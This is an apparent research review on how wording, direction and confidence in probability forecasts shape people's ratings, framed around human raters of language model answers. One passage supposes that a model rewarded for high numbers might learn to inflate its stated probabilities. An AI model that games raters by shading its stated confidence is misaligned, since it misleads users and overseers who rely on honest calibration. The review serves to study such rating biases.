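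A second experiment, with 243 people and a story about a flood or a forest fire, added a range of "10–30% likelihood". "Unlikely" again did worse than either numerical version, and the single number and the range did not differ detectably. A third experiment, with 246 people, found no detectable difference between "20%", "15–25%" and "10–30%", so the advantage of numbers over "unlikely" does not seem to come from their precision. Numerical skill did not detectably change the gap between words and numbers in the first two experiments. However, most participants were good with numbers, so an effect of skill would have been hard to detect.

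The wording affected people's ratings but had no detectable effect on their decisions. In the first experiment, after learning how far the lava had gone, participants saw the same forecast again and decided whether to evacuate a city. In the second, they said how much they would pay for home insurance. The evacuation question may have been a poor measure, because an unnecessary evacuation had no consequences for participants. Still, ratings could contain a bias that doesn't appear in what the raters do later.

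Factors other than direction could also explain these results. People may simply trust speakers who give numbers. Or they may read "unlikely" as much less than 20%, in which case the worse rating was justified. Jenkins and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people saw a chart of past outcomes and filled in a distance that floodwater was "unlikely" to reach. They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant 0%. If the event happens, a 0% forecast gets a Brier score of 1, which is worse than the 0.64 for a 20% forecast.

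### When the low forecast turns out well

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found a way to separate a preference for numbers from an effect of direction. Earlier experiments had covered only forecasts whose wording pointed to the wrong outcome. When something "unlikely" happens, both explanations predict that the number will be rated higher than the word. When it does not happen, a preference for numbers should still favour "20%", but an effect of direction should favour "unlikely", which now points to the right outcome.

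Collins and Mandel asked 258 people in the United States and Canada to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a company called Bayosia. The adviser said that the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to increase substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants read that they had acted on the forecast, investing if the stated chance was high and staying out if it was low. They then learned that the stock had risen or fallen substantially, leaving them richer or poorer than if they had done the opposite. They rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved and how much they would trust the adviser in future. Collins and Mandel combined these three ratings into a credibility score.

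A second experiment repeated the design with 601 people and changed the numbers to 25% and 75%. The table gives the size of each significant difference as Cohen's d.

| Forecast | What the stock did | Which format won? | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low chance of a rise | rose | number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| low chance of a rise | fell | word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| high chance of a rise | rose | neither | – | – |
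| high chance of a rise | fell | neither | – | – |

The second row is strong evidence against the idea that people prefer numbers in general. The high forecasts also fit the directional explanation, since "likely" and "70%" are both positive. Jenkins, Harris and Lark had found in 2017 that numbers protected credibility only when a low forecast turned out wrong. Collins and Mandel's results explain that exception.

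People responded more to whether the likelier outcome occurred than to the direction of the statement. In Collins and Mandel's first experiment, advisers' credibility averaged 6.97 when the likelier outcome occurred and 3.92 when it did not. The exception was the adviser who gave a 20% chance, whose credibility depended much less on what the stock did. Yeung's participants likewise gave "30% fail" about the same rating whatever the result. Collins and Mandel did not compare complementary statements, but they provide some independent support for this part of Yeung's findings because the two studies used different stories and ratings.

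The second experiment also tested whether people read "unlikely" as much lower than the number. Before participants learned the outcome, those who had seen a word said what percentage best captured its meaning. The average for "unlikely" was 48%, far above the 25% that the other advisers had stated. Taken at face value, this makes the result even more striking than the one for the oil forecasters, because people rated "unlikely" lower than 25% when the stock rose, although 48% was the better forecast, and higher when the stock fell, although 48% was the worse one.

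But 48% is an oddly high average for "unlikely", and the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The average and spread would have been about the same if a little over half the participants had answered about 25% and the rest about 75%, perhaps because they were giving the chance that the stock would not rise. Careless answers scattered across the whole scale would also give similar figures. Collins and Mandel say they are unsure why the average was so high. The average is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for their conclusion that people did not read "unlikely" as lower than 25%, and the oil forecasters remain the clearer case.

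### Forecasts as advice

Collins and Mandel think people take the direction of a forecast as a recommendation, then judge the adviser by whether that recommendation worked out. "Unlikely to increase" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" might sound encouraging to someone who thought such gains were rarer.

To test this, they asked participants in the second experiment how clearly the forecast recommended investing or not investing, and how clearly it conveyed the probability. People who had read "unlikely" found the recommendation clearer than the probability, while those who had read "25%" found the probability clearer. The paper contradicts itself about which format conveyed the recommendation more clearly. It was the number according to one sentence in the results, but the word according to the discussion. The sentence in the results is probably a mistake, since the rest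 of the argument depends on the word conveying the recommendation more clearly.

Collins and Mandel then multiplied each participant's rating of the recommendation's clarity by 1 if the likelier outcome had occurred and by −1 if it had not. The product correlated strongly with the adviser's credibility (r = 0.60). Once they controlled for this product, the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome was almost unrelated to credibility. They conclude that people pay little attention to accuracy itself.

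That conclusion goes too far for the numerical forecasts. All of them were 25% or 75%, so the error was always 0.25 when the more likely outcome occurred and 0.75 when it did not. This measure of accuracy had only two values, and the sign of the product already gave the same information. This experiment could hardly show whether people notice how far off a number was, but one with forecasts of 5%, 25% and 45% could.

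The story also encouraged people to hear the forecast as advice. In it, they had acted on the forecast and made or lost a stated amount of money, and the credibility score included credit and blame for the result. Someone checking a factual answer from a language model usually hasn't risked anything on it, so the effect might be weaker there. It could be just as strong when the user has asked whether to do something.

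A reviewer of the paper also pointed out that the numerical forecasts all contained the word "chance", which may itself be positive, while the verbal forecasts did not. Collins and Mandel consider "chance" neutral but could not test this. The volcano and flood experiments used "20% likelihood" and still found an advantage over "unlikely", so the effect does not depend on the word "chance", though "likelihood" might be slightly positive too.

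### "More than 50%" and "less than 70%"

A speaker can also give a number a direction by stating only one limit. Someone who thinks the chance of an event is 60% can truthfully call it "more than 50%" or "less than 70%". *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) reports three experiments on such statements, using climate-related forecasts. "More than" statements led people to think of reasons why the event might happen, much as "possible" does. "Less than" statements more often led them to think of reasons why it might not, as "uncertain" does. People could also take "more than" as a sign that the chance was rising and "less than" as a sign that it was falling.

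If direction works with numeric bounds as it does with words, people should rate "more than 50%" higher when the event happens and "less than 70%" higher when it does not. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) conjecture that some listeners might even prefer "at least a 50% chance" to an exact 60% after the event has happened, but their experiments concern forecasts of amounts, such as how far a flood will reach.

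In one of these experiments, 248 people compared two geologists. Geologist A gave a 50% probability that floodwater would extend 4–7 km, and geologist B gave a 90% probability that it would extend 2–9 km. The two forecasts are compatible, because a 50% range becomes a 90% range when it is widened far enough. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside A's range and inside B's or at its edge. They rated A 3.17 and B 6.06 on average, on a scale from 1 ("completely wrong") to 7 ("completely right").

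A 50% range should miss half the time, so a single miss is weak evidence against it. Teigen and colleagues do not claim that there is one correct rating in such a case. Still, if both geologists had the same expectations, they considered a distance of 8 km equally likely, and the difference of nearly three points in the ratings they received came from how much of those expectations each had chosen to state.

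People also gave the limits more weight than the forecaster's best guess. In another experiment, 170 Norwegian students each read one forecast of a flood that later reached 8 km. Some read a range of 2–8 km, with 5 km most likely, and others read a range of 5–7 km, with 6 km most likely. The second forecast had the closer best guess, but the students rated the first as more correct. Telling them that the wide range was 90% likely and the narrow one 70% likely made no detectable difference. Skill with numbers did not appear to reduce the effect either.

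As in the congruency effect with numbers, people giving these ratings seem to check whether the outcome is among those the speaker mentioned and pay little attention to the probability. Such ratings would make a calibrated forecaster who gives 50% ranges look wrong half the time, and an equally calibrated one who gives 90% ranges look wrong one time in ten. So a speaker who wanted good ratings would learn to give wide ranges.

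This would only work up to a point, because people also want estimates to be informative. Teigen and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Foster that used the air distance between Chicago and New York, which is 713 miles. Ninety per cent of participants preferred an estimate of 730–780 miles to one of 700–1,500 miles, even though only the second range, which is so wide that it is nearly useless, contains the correct distance.

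The word "can" may let a speaker avoid both problems. In their last experiment, Teigen and colleagues told 195 students that experts expected a lake to rise by 20–60 cm. The students filled in the number for two experts' forecasts, one giving the "most likely" rise and the other saying how much the lake "can" rise. Half wrote 40 cm for "most likely", and 79% wrote 60 cm for "can". They then learned the actual rise and rated both experts. Among students who had given these answers, ratings of the "most likely" forecast fell steadily as the rise went further above 40 cm. The "can" forecast still received good ratings when the lake rose by 70 cm, more than anyone had predicted. "Can" suggests a large rise without ruling out a larger one, so the students had little reason to call the forecast wrong.

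## Which statements do raters prefer before the outcome is known?

People who rate a language model's answers often never learn whether the outcome the model called more likely happened. Experiments with human forecasters and advisers show that wording also affects ratings made without knowing the outcome. But some of the results concern how sure the speaker sounds rather than which outcome the speaker names.

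### 70% for a team, or 30% for the same team

Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince ran eight studies in which people read a high forecast (a 70% chance that something would happen) or a low one (30%). The topics included which team would win a basketball game, whether a share price would go up or down, and whether a book would get published. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), people thought the forecaster who said 70% was more confident and trustworthy and had done more research. They also judged the 70% forecast more accurate. This is the level effect, in which a statement or its speaker gets a better rating because the stated probability is high.

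A forecaster who gives team A a 70% chance of winning and one who gives it 30% disagree about who will win, but they are equally confident. A 30% chance for A means a 70% chance for B, so both forecasts are 20 points from an even chance. The numbers don't show which forecaster is right or has worked harder. Raters who know the teams may have a reason to prefer one forecast, but raters who don't know them have no reason to prefer either.

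These forecasts express different beliefs, so they are not complementary statements. The result still bears on complementary statements when the two outcomes are interchangeable. If A and B are only names to the rater, "30% for A" and "30% for B" should get the same rating. People who prefer "70% for A" to "30% for A" should then also prefer it to "30% for B", which expresses the same belief as "70% for A". The argument is weaker for the book, because publication and rejection are different kinds of event, and people may not hear "a 70% chance of rejection" the same way as "a 70% chance of publication".

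Bagchi and Ince think people focus on the event named in the forecast and neglect the alternative. They suggest that pundits, meteorologists and stock analysts may want to highlight their predictions when the probabilities are high. A forecaster could do this honestly by always giving the probability of the more likely outcome, but a language model rewarded for high numbers might also learn to inflate them.

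The summary reports which forecast people preferred but not by how much, which makes the level effect hard to compare with the congruency effect. The level effect may fade once people learn what happened. In Collins and Mandel's first financial-adviser experiment, where everyone knew what the stock had done, there was no detectable difference in average credibility between high and low forecasts. Yeung's bus-pass vote gave a similar result. But neither experiment took ratings before the outcome was known, so they can't show that the effect faded.

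### Choosing a coin toss

If people like a 70% forecast simply because it sounds sure, they should also like a very low one, which sounds just as sure that the event won't happen. In a conference poster, *How Helpful is a Coin Toss?*, Naborn and Perfecto (2022) tested a similar idea, using a model's record of accuracy instead of the chance of an event. When there are only two possible outcomes, a model that is right 50% of the time is worthless, but one that is right 30% of the time is useful because anyone who predicts the opposite will be right 70% of the time.

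In one experiment, 278 people could earn 50 cents by predicting the winner of a real baseball game. They first chose whether to see the prediction of a model with 50% accuracy or one with 30% accuracy, and 78% chose the 50% model. Following that model would earn 25 cents on average, the same as guessing, while betting against the 30% model would earn 35 cents. In another experiment, 289 people rated how helpful a travel website's prediction would be for deciding whether to buy a ticket or wait. On a 20-point scale, the website with 50% accuracy averaged 8.85 and the one with 30% accuracy averaged 7.10.

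Naborn and Perfecto also asked 749 people to choose a model, then to pause, think deeply and choose again. At first, 645 of them (86%) chose the coin toss. On the second choice, 73 of these switched to the more useful model, and two people switched the other way. (One sentence on the poster gives the switches in the opposite direction, but the poster's table of choices and its conclusion both contradict that sentence.) Deliberation can correct the error, as the poster concludes, but it did so for only about one in nine of the people who had made it.

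The poster is indirect evidence about forecasts, because "30% accurate" sounds like a judgment of a model's quality, unlike "a 30% chance for A". But it does show that many people fail to invert a low percentage even when doing so would earn them money. They rejected the more informative source, so a preference for informative sources cannot explain their choice.

### What "unlikely" suggests about the evidence

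A forecast's wording can also change how well supported it seems. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its authors use "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people to test whether positive phrases such as "a small probability" would make the same science look stronger.

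In the second experiment, people took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%, so a lower perceived probability would not explain a worse response to "unlikely". Participants imagined a climate scientist using one of the phrases about a rise in temperature during a televised discussion. Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility".

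The third experiment used newspaper headlines because a televised discussion may itself suggest an argument. The 414 participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast and how much it was based on objective evidence. For a forecast that Australia would be two degrees warmer by 2050, "a small possibility" received much higher estimates than "unlikely" for both agreement (d = 1.17) and evidence (d = 0.77). For a forecast that rain and snow in Africa would decrease by 20%, the differences were smaller (d = 0.21 and 0.16), and the difference for evidence was not statistically significant.

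The topic may matter so much because most people in Britain, where the participants lived, have heard that scientists expect warming. A headline that calls warming "unlikely" seems to contradict those scientists, so readers may reasonably conclude that few of them would agree with it. People probably have weaker expectations about African rainfall.

The sixth experiment supports this reading. In it, 873 people said what they expected before they saw a forecast. "Unlikely" did worse than "a small probability" when the forecast concerned UK warming of more than 2.3°C, which was less than people already expected. The wording made no significant difference to perceived agreement or evidence when the figure was 4.1°C, or when the forecast concerned winter rain and snow in the UK. Raters who don't know the outcome may therefore use their own expectations in its place, and mark down a phrase that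 points away from what they expect.

That could also explain why Jenkins and colleagues found no robust difference in credibility between "unlikely" and "20%" before people learned the outcome, since hardly anyone has expectations about how far lava from an invented volcano will flow. Collins and Mandel suggest another explanation, that people who have read a few sentences about an invented expert have no proper basis for rating that expert's credibility. They therefore took ratings only after revealing the outcome. This is a fair objection to the experiments, but people who rate AI answers often lack a proper basis too and have to give a rating anyway.

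### When the high-probability statement loses

In the fifth experiment, Juanchich and colleagues included complementary statements. Each of 802 people read one version of an IPCC forecast about global warming.

| Forecast | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who thought it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
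| There is a small probability that warming will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that warming will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The second and fourth forecasts are complementary, and the one that states a low probability had the higher rating, by 19 scientists in 100. The level effect predicts the opposite. The ratings instead follow the outcome that each forecast points to, at about 40 for the two that point to less warming and about 60 for the two that point to more. The gap between "unlikely" and "a small probability" is about 0.6 standard deviations. Education, political conservatism and knowledge of the IPCC did not account for the differences. The wording had no detectable effect on people's concern about climate change.

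The fourth experiment gave a different result. Some of its 497 participants read that the temperature in 2100 was "unlikely" to be more than 2°C warmer than in 1950, while others read that it was "likely" to be less than 2°C warmer. Both forecasts point to less warming, so expectations alone should not favour either. Yet across this pair and a similar pair about sea level, participants rated the "likely" version as having more agreement among scientists and better evidence. The wording accounted for about 9% of the variation in perceived agreement and 5% of the variation in perceived evidence, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

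Juanchich and colleagues suggest that "likely" lost its advantage in the fifth experiment because the forecast also contained a "not". Another possible explanation is that the "likely" forecasts in the fourth experiment covered a wider range of outcomes than the "unlikely" ones, which could have made them easier to agree with. The two experiments show that naming the more likely outcome does not guarantee a better rating, at least when raters already have opinions on the subject.

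### A game about landslides

*Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) seems to show that people trust positive wording more but find negative wording more useful. In the study, 55 people recruited through a university played a game in which they read landslide forecasts and decided whether to evacuate. The forecasts used either negative phrases such as "unlikely" or positive ones such as "a small probability", and people took the two sets to mean similar probabilities. After each of 48 decisions, the players learned whether there had been a landslide.

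Positive wording made players more willing to evacuate. With positive wording, they failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of rounds, compared with 11% with negative wording, but they evacuated needlessly in 31% of rounds, compared with 17%. They made more wrong decisions overall with positive wording but earned more points, because they lost 50 points for missing a landslide and only 5 for a needless evacuation. With these payoffs, evacuating was worthwhile whenever the chance of a landslide was above about 7%.

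After the game, when players had seen the outcomes, they rated how useful, informative and accurate each forecast had been. They rated the negative phrases higher overall, even though the positive ones had earned them more points. The chance of a landslide was 1%, 10%, 33% or 66%, depending on the forecast. Negative phrases got better ratings at the three lower levels, where there was usually no landslide, and positive phrases got better ratings at the highest level, where there usually was one. Players may have preferred the wording that had more often pointed to what happened.

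The trust ratings also don't show which wording people would trust before the outcome is known. Players rated the forecaster after imagining that a community had relied on the forecast and stayed, and that a landslide had then caused many casualties. They blamed the forecaster less, and trusted the forecaster more for next time, when the wording had been positive and so had pointed to the outcome that occurred.

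### Do people dislike uncertainty itself?

There is some reason to suspect that raters dislike every admission of uncertainty. If they did, they would mark down "a 70% chance" as well as "a 30% chance", and the remedy would have little to do with which outcome a statement names. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reviews research on the "confidence heuristic", people's tendency to presume that someone who shows more confidence knows more. Some studies found that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily check who was right. Keren and Teigen (2001) also argued that lay people prefer definitive predictions, so that a 90% forecast seems better to them than a 70% one.

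Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated the adviser's confidence from the uncertainty of the advice in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of them, participants received and rated advice about sports games before the games were played. They rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results for several wordings of the advice.

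| Advice | Rating, compared with "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win | lower |
| The Cubs will probably win | lower |
| I am X% confident that the Cubs will win | about the same |
| The Cubs are more likely to win | no lower |
| There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win | higher |
| There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win | higher |

People rated advisers lower for expressing doubt about themselves, but they did not treat a probability as that kind of doubt. They preferred even a 57% chance to a flat prediction. When they had to choose between two advisers, about 84% chose the one who gave an approximate chance if that adviser came first, and about 82% did if that adviser came second.

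In the later paper by Gaertig and Simmons, which covers 12 studies and 17,615 people, participants' actions agreed with the ratings. Participants made a forecast, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, they chose whether their own forecast or the adviser's would determine their bonus. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range relied on the advice more, though the difference was not always significant.

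This suggests that raters would not necessarily score a language model lower for saying "there's a 70% chance it's Canberra" than for saying "it's Canberra", but they probably would for "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra". The advisers in these studies were mostly predicting sport, where people know that upsets happen. Raters might be less tolerant of a percentage when they think a question has a settled answer.

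### Direction or confidence?

The statements about the Cubs differ in how much confidence they express, but nearly all point to the same outcome. Direction therefore cannot explain why "will probably win" gets a lower rating than "will win", or why "a 57% chance" gets a higher one. "I am not sure" is harder to classify because it expresses doubt but is also negatively worded, which may make people think of reasons why the Cubs would lose. Since "probably" gets a lower rating without any negative wording, lack of confidence can lower a rating by itself.

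Raters who prefer 90% over 70% are also responding mainly to confidence. When both numbers refer to the same outcome, the 90% forecast is sharper, and someone who believes both forecasters are calibrated has good reason to prefer it. One of the 2018 studies found that people's preference for a stated chance over a flat prediction grew as the stated chance rose. The same reasoning applies there, because a higher number is also a sharper forecast when the advice names the favourite.

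Sharpness doesn't explain the preference for 70% over 30%, because the two forecasts are equally sharp. The phrases "unlikely" and "a small probability" are also equally sharp when people translate them into about the same number. These preferences depend on the direction of the statement, although in the climate experiments they also depend on what the raters already believe.

A direct test would be to have people who know nothing about two teams rate "a 10% chance that A wins" and "a 40% chance that A wins". The first forecast is much more confident, since it implies a 90% chance that B wins, so people who value confidence in either direction should prefer it, while people who favor higher numbers should prefer the second. The popularity of Naborn and Perfecto's coin toss suggests that many would choose the 40% forecast.

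## Why does the named outcome count for so much, and is that a mistake?

Raters who know how an event turned out tend to give a forecast credit for naming the outcome that happened, even if the forecast called it unlikely. Research on judgement has produced at least six possible explanations, and under most of them the tendency is an error. But the raters may be acting reasonably, because a listener can learn something about a speaker from which of two equivalent wordings the speaker chooses.

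The difference matters when training a model on such ratings. Pointing out that two statements are equivalent might help raters who misunderstood a number, but raters who inferred something about the speaker would have no reason to change their ratings.

### Keeping the gist and losing the number

Yeung based the congruency hypothesis on fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd first applied to choices between gambles. The theory holds that people store information both exactly and as a gist, and that they decide using the roughest gist that still separates the options. Yeung's example is the 2014 Super Bowl, which Denver lost. The gist of "an 80% chance that Denver will win" is "some chance that Denver will win". The gist of "a 20% chance that Denver will lose" is "some chance that Denver will lose", and only this second gist matches the result.

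The theory has predicted choices about gambles well. Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner gave 558 people problems such as one about a disease that threatens 12 species of fish. One option would save 4 species for certain. The other was a gamble with a one-third probability that all 12 would survive and a two-thirds probability that none would. Across four such problems, people took the gamble 30% of the time when the options described survival and 61% when they described deaths.

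Kühberger and Tanner then cut the part of the gamble's description that said nothing would survive or, in the other wording, that nothing would die. Both options now had the same gist, either "some fish will survive" or "some fish will die", so fuzzy-trace theory predicted that the wording would stop mattering. Its main rival, prospect theory, predicted that the wording would matter as much as before, because an outcome in which nobody gains or loses anything adds no value to a gamble. People took the gamble 52% of the time with one wording and 48% with the other, as fuzzy-trace theory had predicted. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and confirmed the main findings. They confirmed them again in two further studies that varied the probabilities and the average payoffs.

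Ratings of forecasts fit the theory less well. If people kept only "some chance" and the named outcome, all congruent statements would get about the same rating. But in Yeung's bus-pass vote, "70% pass" got a much higher rating when the proposition passed than "30% fail" got when it failed. People must have used the number, or at least noticed which side of 50% it was on.

Under the theory, people can also use a finer gist when the crude one isn't enough. The finer gist of the football forecasts might be "A will probably win" and "B probably won't win". These mean the same thing and both look wrong when B wins, so they would produce no congruency effect. The theory can fit the data only if people sometimes use the crude gist and sometimes the finer one, and it doesn't predict when they will switch. It also has to assume that people treat the mention of an outcome as a prediction that it will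 happen, because "there is some chance that A will win" is true whoever wins.

### Matching an outcome with an outcome

Yeung also considers an explanation based on compatibility, the principle that people give too much weight to information that fits easily with the response they have to make. A rater who learns that A won can compare that more easily with "A will win" than with "70%". On this account, people remember the number but find it harder to use, which fits the bus-pass ratings better than the idea that they discard it.

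In Yeung's first football experiment, ratings were no higher when the forecast and the result mentioned the same university. So if people are matching the forecast to the result, they would have to be comparing events rather than words.

A memory test could help separate the two accounts. If people remember only the gist, they should have trouble recalling whether a forecast was 20% or 30%, whereas under the compatibility account they could remember the number and still neglect it. Yeung included a surprise memory test in the experiment about investment analysts, but it covered only which of the predicted events had happened. If compatibility is the cause, the effect should also shrink when the result is itself a number, such as how often a forecaster's 70% forecasts came true.

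Another possibility is that people don't work out the unstated half of a forecast. Someone who reads that B has a 20% chance might not infer that A has an 80% chance. Yeung rejects this explanation because ratings still differed after participants had read both halves. But the gap shrank, so this failure could still explain part of the effect.

### Attention to the described event

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, says that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For instance, people tend to think a death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" is likelier than a death from "natural causes", because the longer description reminds them of more possibilities. In the theory, each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for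 it comes to mind. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The formula counts against this explanation of the congruency effect. Swapping A and B gives s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), and the two probabilities add up to 1. So someone who follows the formula and thinks A has a 70% chance will also think B has a 30% chance, provided that the two descriptions stay the same. The theory also concerns how people arrive at a probability, whereas Yeung's participants were grading one that somebody else had given.

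Describing an event may direct attention to it. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre tested this with forecasts about a share price. Their 597 participants read that an analyst thought the price was, for example, "30–40% likely" to be higher in a year. When asked which possibility such a statement draws attention to, they mostly pointed to a rise, even though a rise was the less likely outcome at 30–40%.

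Participants also estimated the chance of a rise after reading one analyst's forecast, and again after reading that a second analyst had made the same forecast. A second forecast of "30–40%" raised their estimates about as much as a second forecast of "60–70%" did. Participants responded as if the second forecast were another reason to expect a rise, even though both analysts in the "30–40%" case thought a rise was less likely than not. An earlier study by other researchers had found little change with numerical forecasts, so this result needs to be replicated.

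The results for words were stronger. Hearing "a chance" from both analysts raised people's estimates, and hearing "not completely certain" from both lowered them, even though people took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%. If people treat the mention of an event as a reason to expect it, they may also treat a forecast that mentions the event as partly predicting it, and so credit the forecaster when the event happens.

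### Lower bounds and overconfidence

A number can also mean a minimum, as when someone with 25 dollars says "I have 20 dollars". If raters read forecasts this way, "a 20% chance that B wins" would allow B to be the favourite, but "an 80% chance that A wins" would mean B's chance is at most 20%. The two statements would then express different beliefs, and raters would be right to prefer the one about B if B won.

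Yeung found no sign that the participants who doubted the two wordings were equivalent had read each number as a minimum. The other participants agreed that the wordings were logically equivalent, which they should not have done if they had read the numbers that way. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people may not be able to describe how they interpreted a number. Asking raters which probabilities are consistent with "80%" would test the idea more directly.

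Raters punishing forecasters who seemed too sure of themselves can't be the main cause, though it might make the effect larger in some cases. Yeung found that people preferred "70% pass" to "30% fail" when the proposition passed, and the experiment with investment analysts showed no link between apparent confidence and judged accuracy.

### Wanting forecasts to be exactly right

People may care more about whether a prediction is right than about how far off it is. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of this preference. The studies tested single best guesses, such as a temperature of 66 degrees, not probabilities.

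In the first study, about 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. When people predicted the next flower, 68% gave an answer within half a petal of 5. A guess of 5 had the best chance of being exactly right, but it would be further off on average than a guess of 4. In a supplementary study, people chose between three models, and 61% chose the one that predicted the most common number over those that predicted the average or the median (4).

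Dietvorst attributes this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, if the penalty for an error e is the square root of e, an error of 4 is only twice as bad as an error of 1. In one study, people rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with predictions about the flower that were off by zero to five petals. The first petal of error lowered their ratings by 2.3 points, and no later petal lowered them by more than 0.95.

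In three other studies of about 500 people each, participants watched two models make a series of predictions and then chose one to determine their bonus.

| Model that was sometimes exactly right | Model that was never exactly right | Chose the sometimes-right model |
|---|---|---|
| right 8 times in 9, once off by 9 | off by 1 eight times, once off by 8 | 87% |
| right 6 times in 9, otherwise off by 3, 7 or 11 | off by between 1 and 7 | 87% |
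| right 2 times in 10, otherwise off by 4 or 8 | always off by 1 | 8% |

For the middle row's pair, the bonus fell with the square of the error, so people who chose the sometimes-right model gave up about 6 cents on average from a bonus of a little over a dollar. In the bottom row, nearly everyone preferred a model that was always close over one that was occasionally perfect but usually far off, which shows that the wish to be exactly right has limits.

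Diminishing sensitivity can't explain the congruency effect by itself. A forecast of 70% for A and a forecast of 30% for B are equally far from the truth, whoever wins, so any penalty that depends only on the size of the error will treat them alike. Diminishing sensitivity could matter only if raters first turned "a 30% chance that B wins" into the prediction "B will win" and then marked that prediction right or wrong. Dietvorst's results may explain why people want to mark forecasts right or wrong, but they don't explain why people would take the named outcome as the prediction when the forecaster has called it unlikely.

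The results for numerical skill also suggest that the two preferences have different causes. In one of Dietvorst's studies, people who got all three questions right on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict one of the most common outcomes (70%) than people who got none right (33%, though there were only 15 of them). In Yeung's experiment, people with better numerical skills were less likely to favour the congruent analyst.

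### What listeners can infer from a choice of wording

People rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two explanations for this kind of result. The traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations, so the preference is a bias, because the two labels mean the same thing. The alternative is that "75% lean" suggests the beef is leaner than usual, and people sensibly take this into account.

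Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie propose the alternative in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). They argue that responding differently to two logically equivalent wordings is a mistake only if the wordings are also "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. When listeners can infer something relevant, the wording leaks information.

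The reasoning, which Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, set out in more detail, begins with how listeners learn things. A listener never receives a bare fact, only the fact that somebody chose to say a certain sentence. Suppose a speaker can use wording "A" or wording "B", and is likelier to use "A" when some condition C holds:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

By Bayes' rule, C is then more probable after the listener hears "A" than after the listener hears "B":

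P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

If C matters to the listener's decision, a rational listener will respond differently to the two wordings.

Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers choose wordings in this way. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. For some, the die had five black sides and one white side, and for others it had five white sides and one black. Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted some of the dice so that the rarer colour often came up more than expected. When black and white came up three times each, participants could describe the result by either colour. 83% said how often black had come up when black was the rarer colour on the die, compared with only 36% when it was the more common colour. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

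A listener could use this habit to infer which colour is rarer on the die. Suppose the die was equally likely to be mostly black or mostly white, and the speaker says that black came up three times out of six. The chance that black is the rarer colour is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker says instead that white came up three times out of six, the chance is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two sentences report the same result but support different conclusions about what the speaker expected.

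Another experiment suggests that listeners do make such inferences. Participants had a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other, then to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. Participants didn't realise the experiment was about how they interpreted the phrase.

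Speakers can convey approval or disapproval in this way, as well as expectations. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe either an excellent research team or a terrible one, with the same proportion of successful projects in both cases. People were much more likely to give the excellent team's success rate, and to describe the terrible team by its failures. A listener who hears the success rate can therefore reasonably suspect that the speaker thinks well of the team.

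### When speakers choose negative phrases

Speakers follow similar habits when they describe probabilities. In *Is guilt 'likely' or 'not certain'?*, Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) asked people about profilers who were telling the police how likely a suspect was to be guilty. Participants expected a profiler to use a positive phrase, such as "a chance", if the probability had risen since an earlier estimate, and a negative one, such as "not certain", if it had fallen. They expected the same pattern when the profiler's estimate was higher or lower than a previous speaker's. Juanchich and colleagues found no such contrast when participants chose phrases for two different suspects, so the habit may depend on having another estimate of the same event for comparison.

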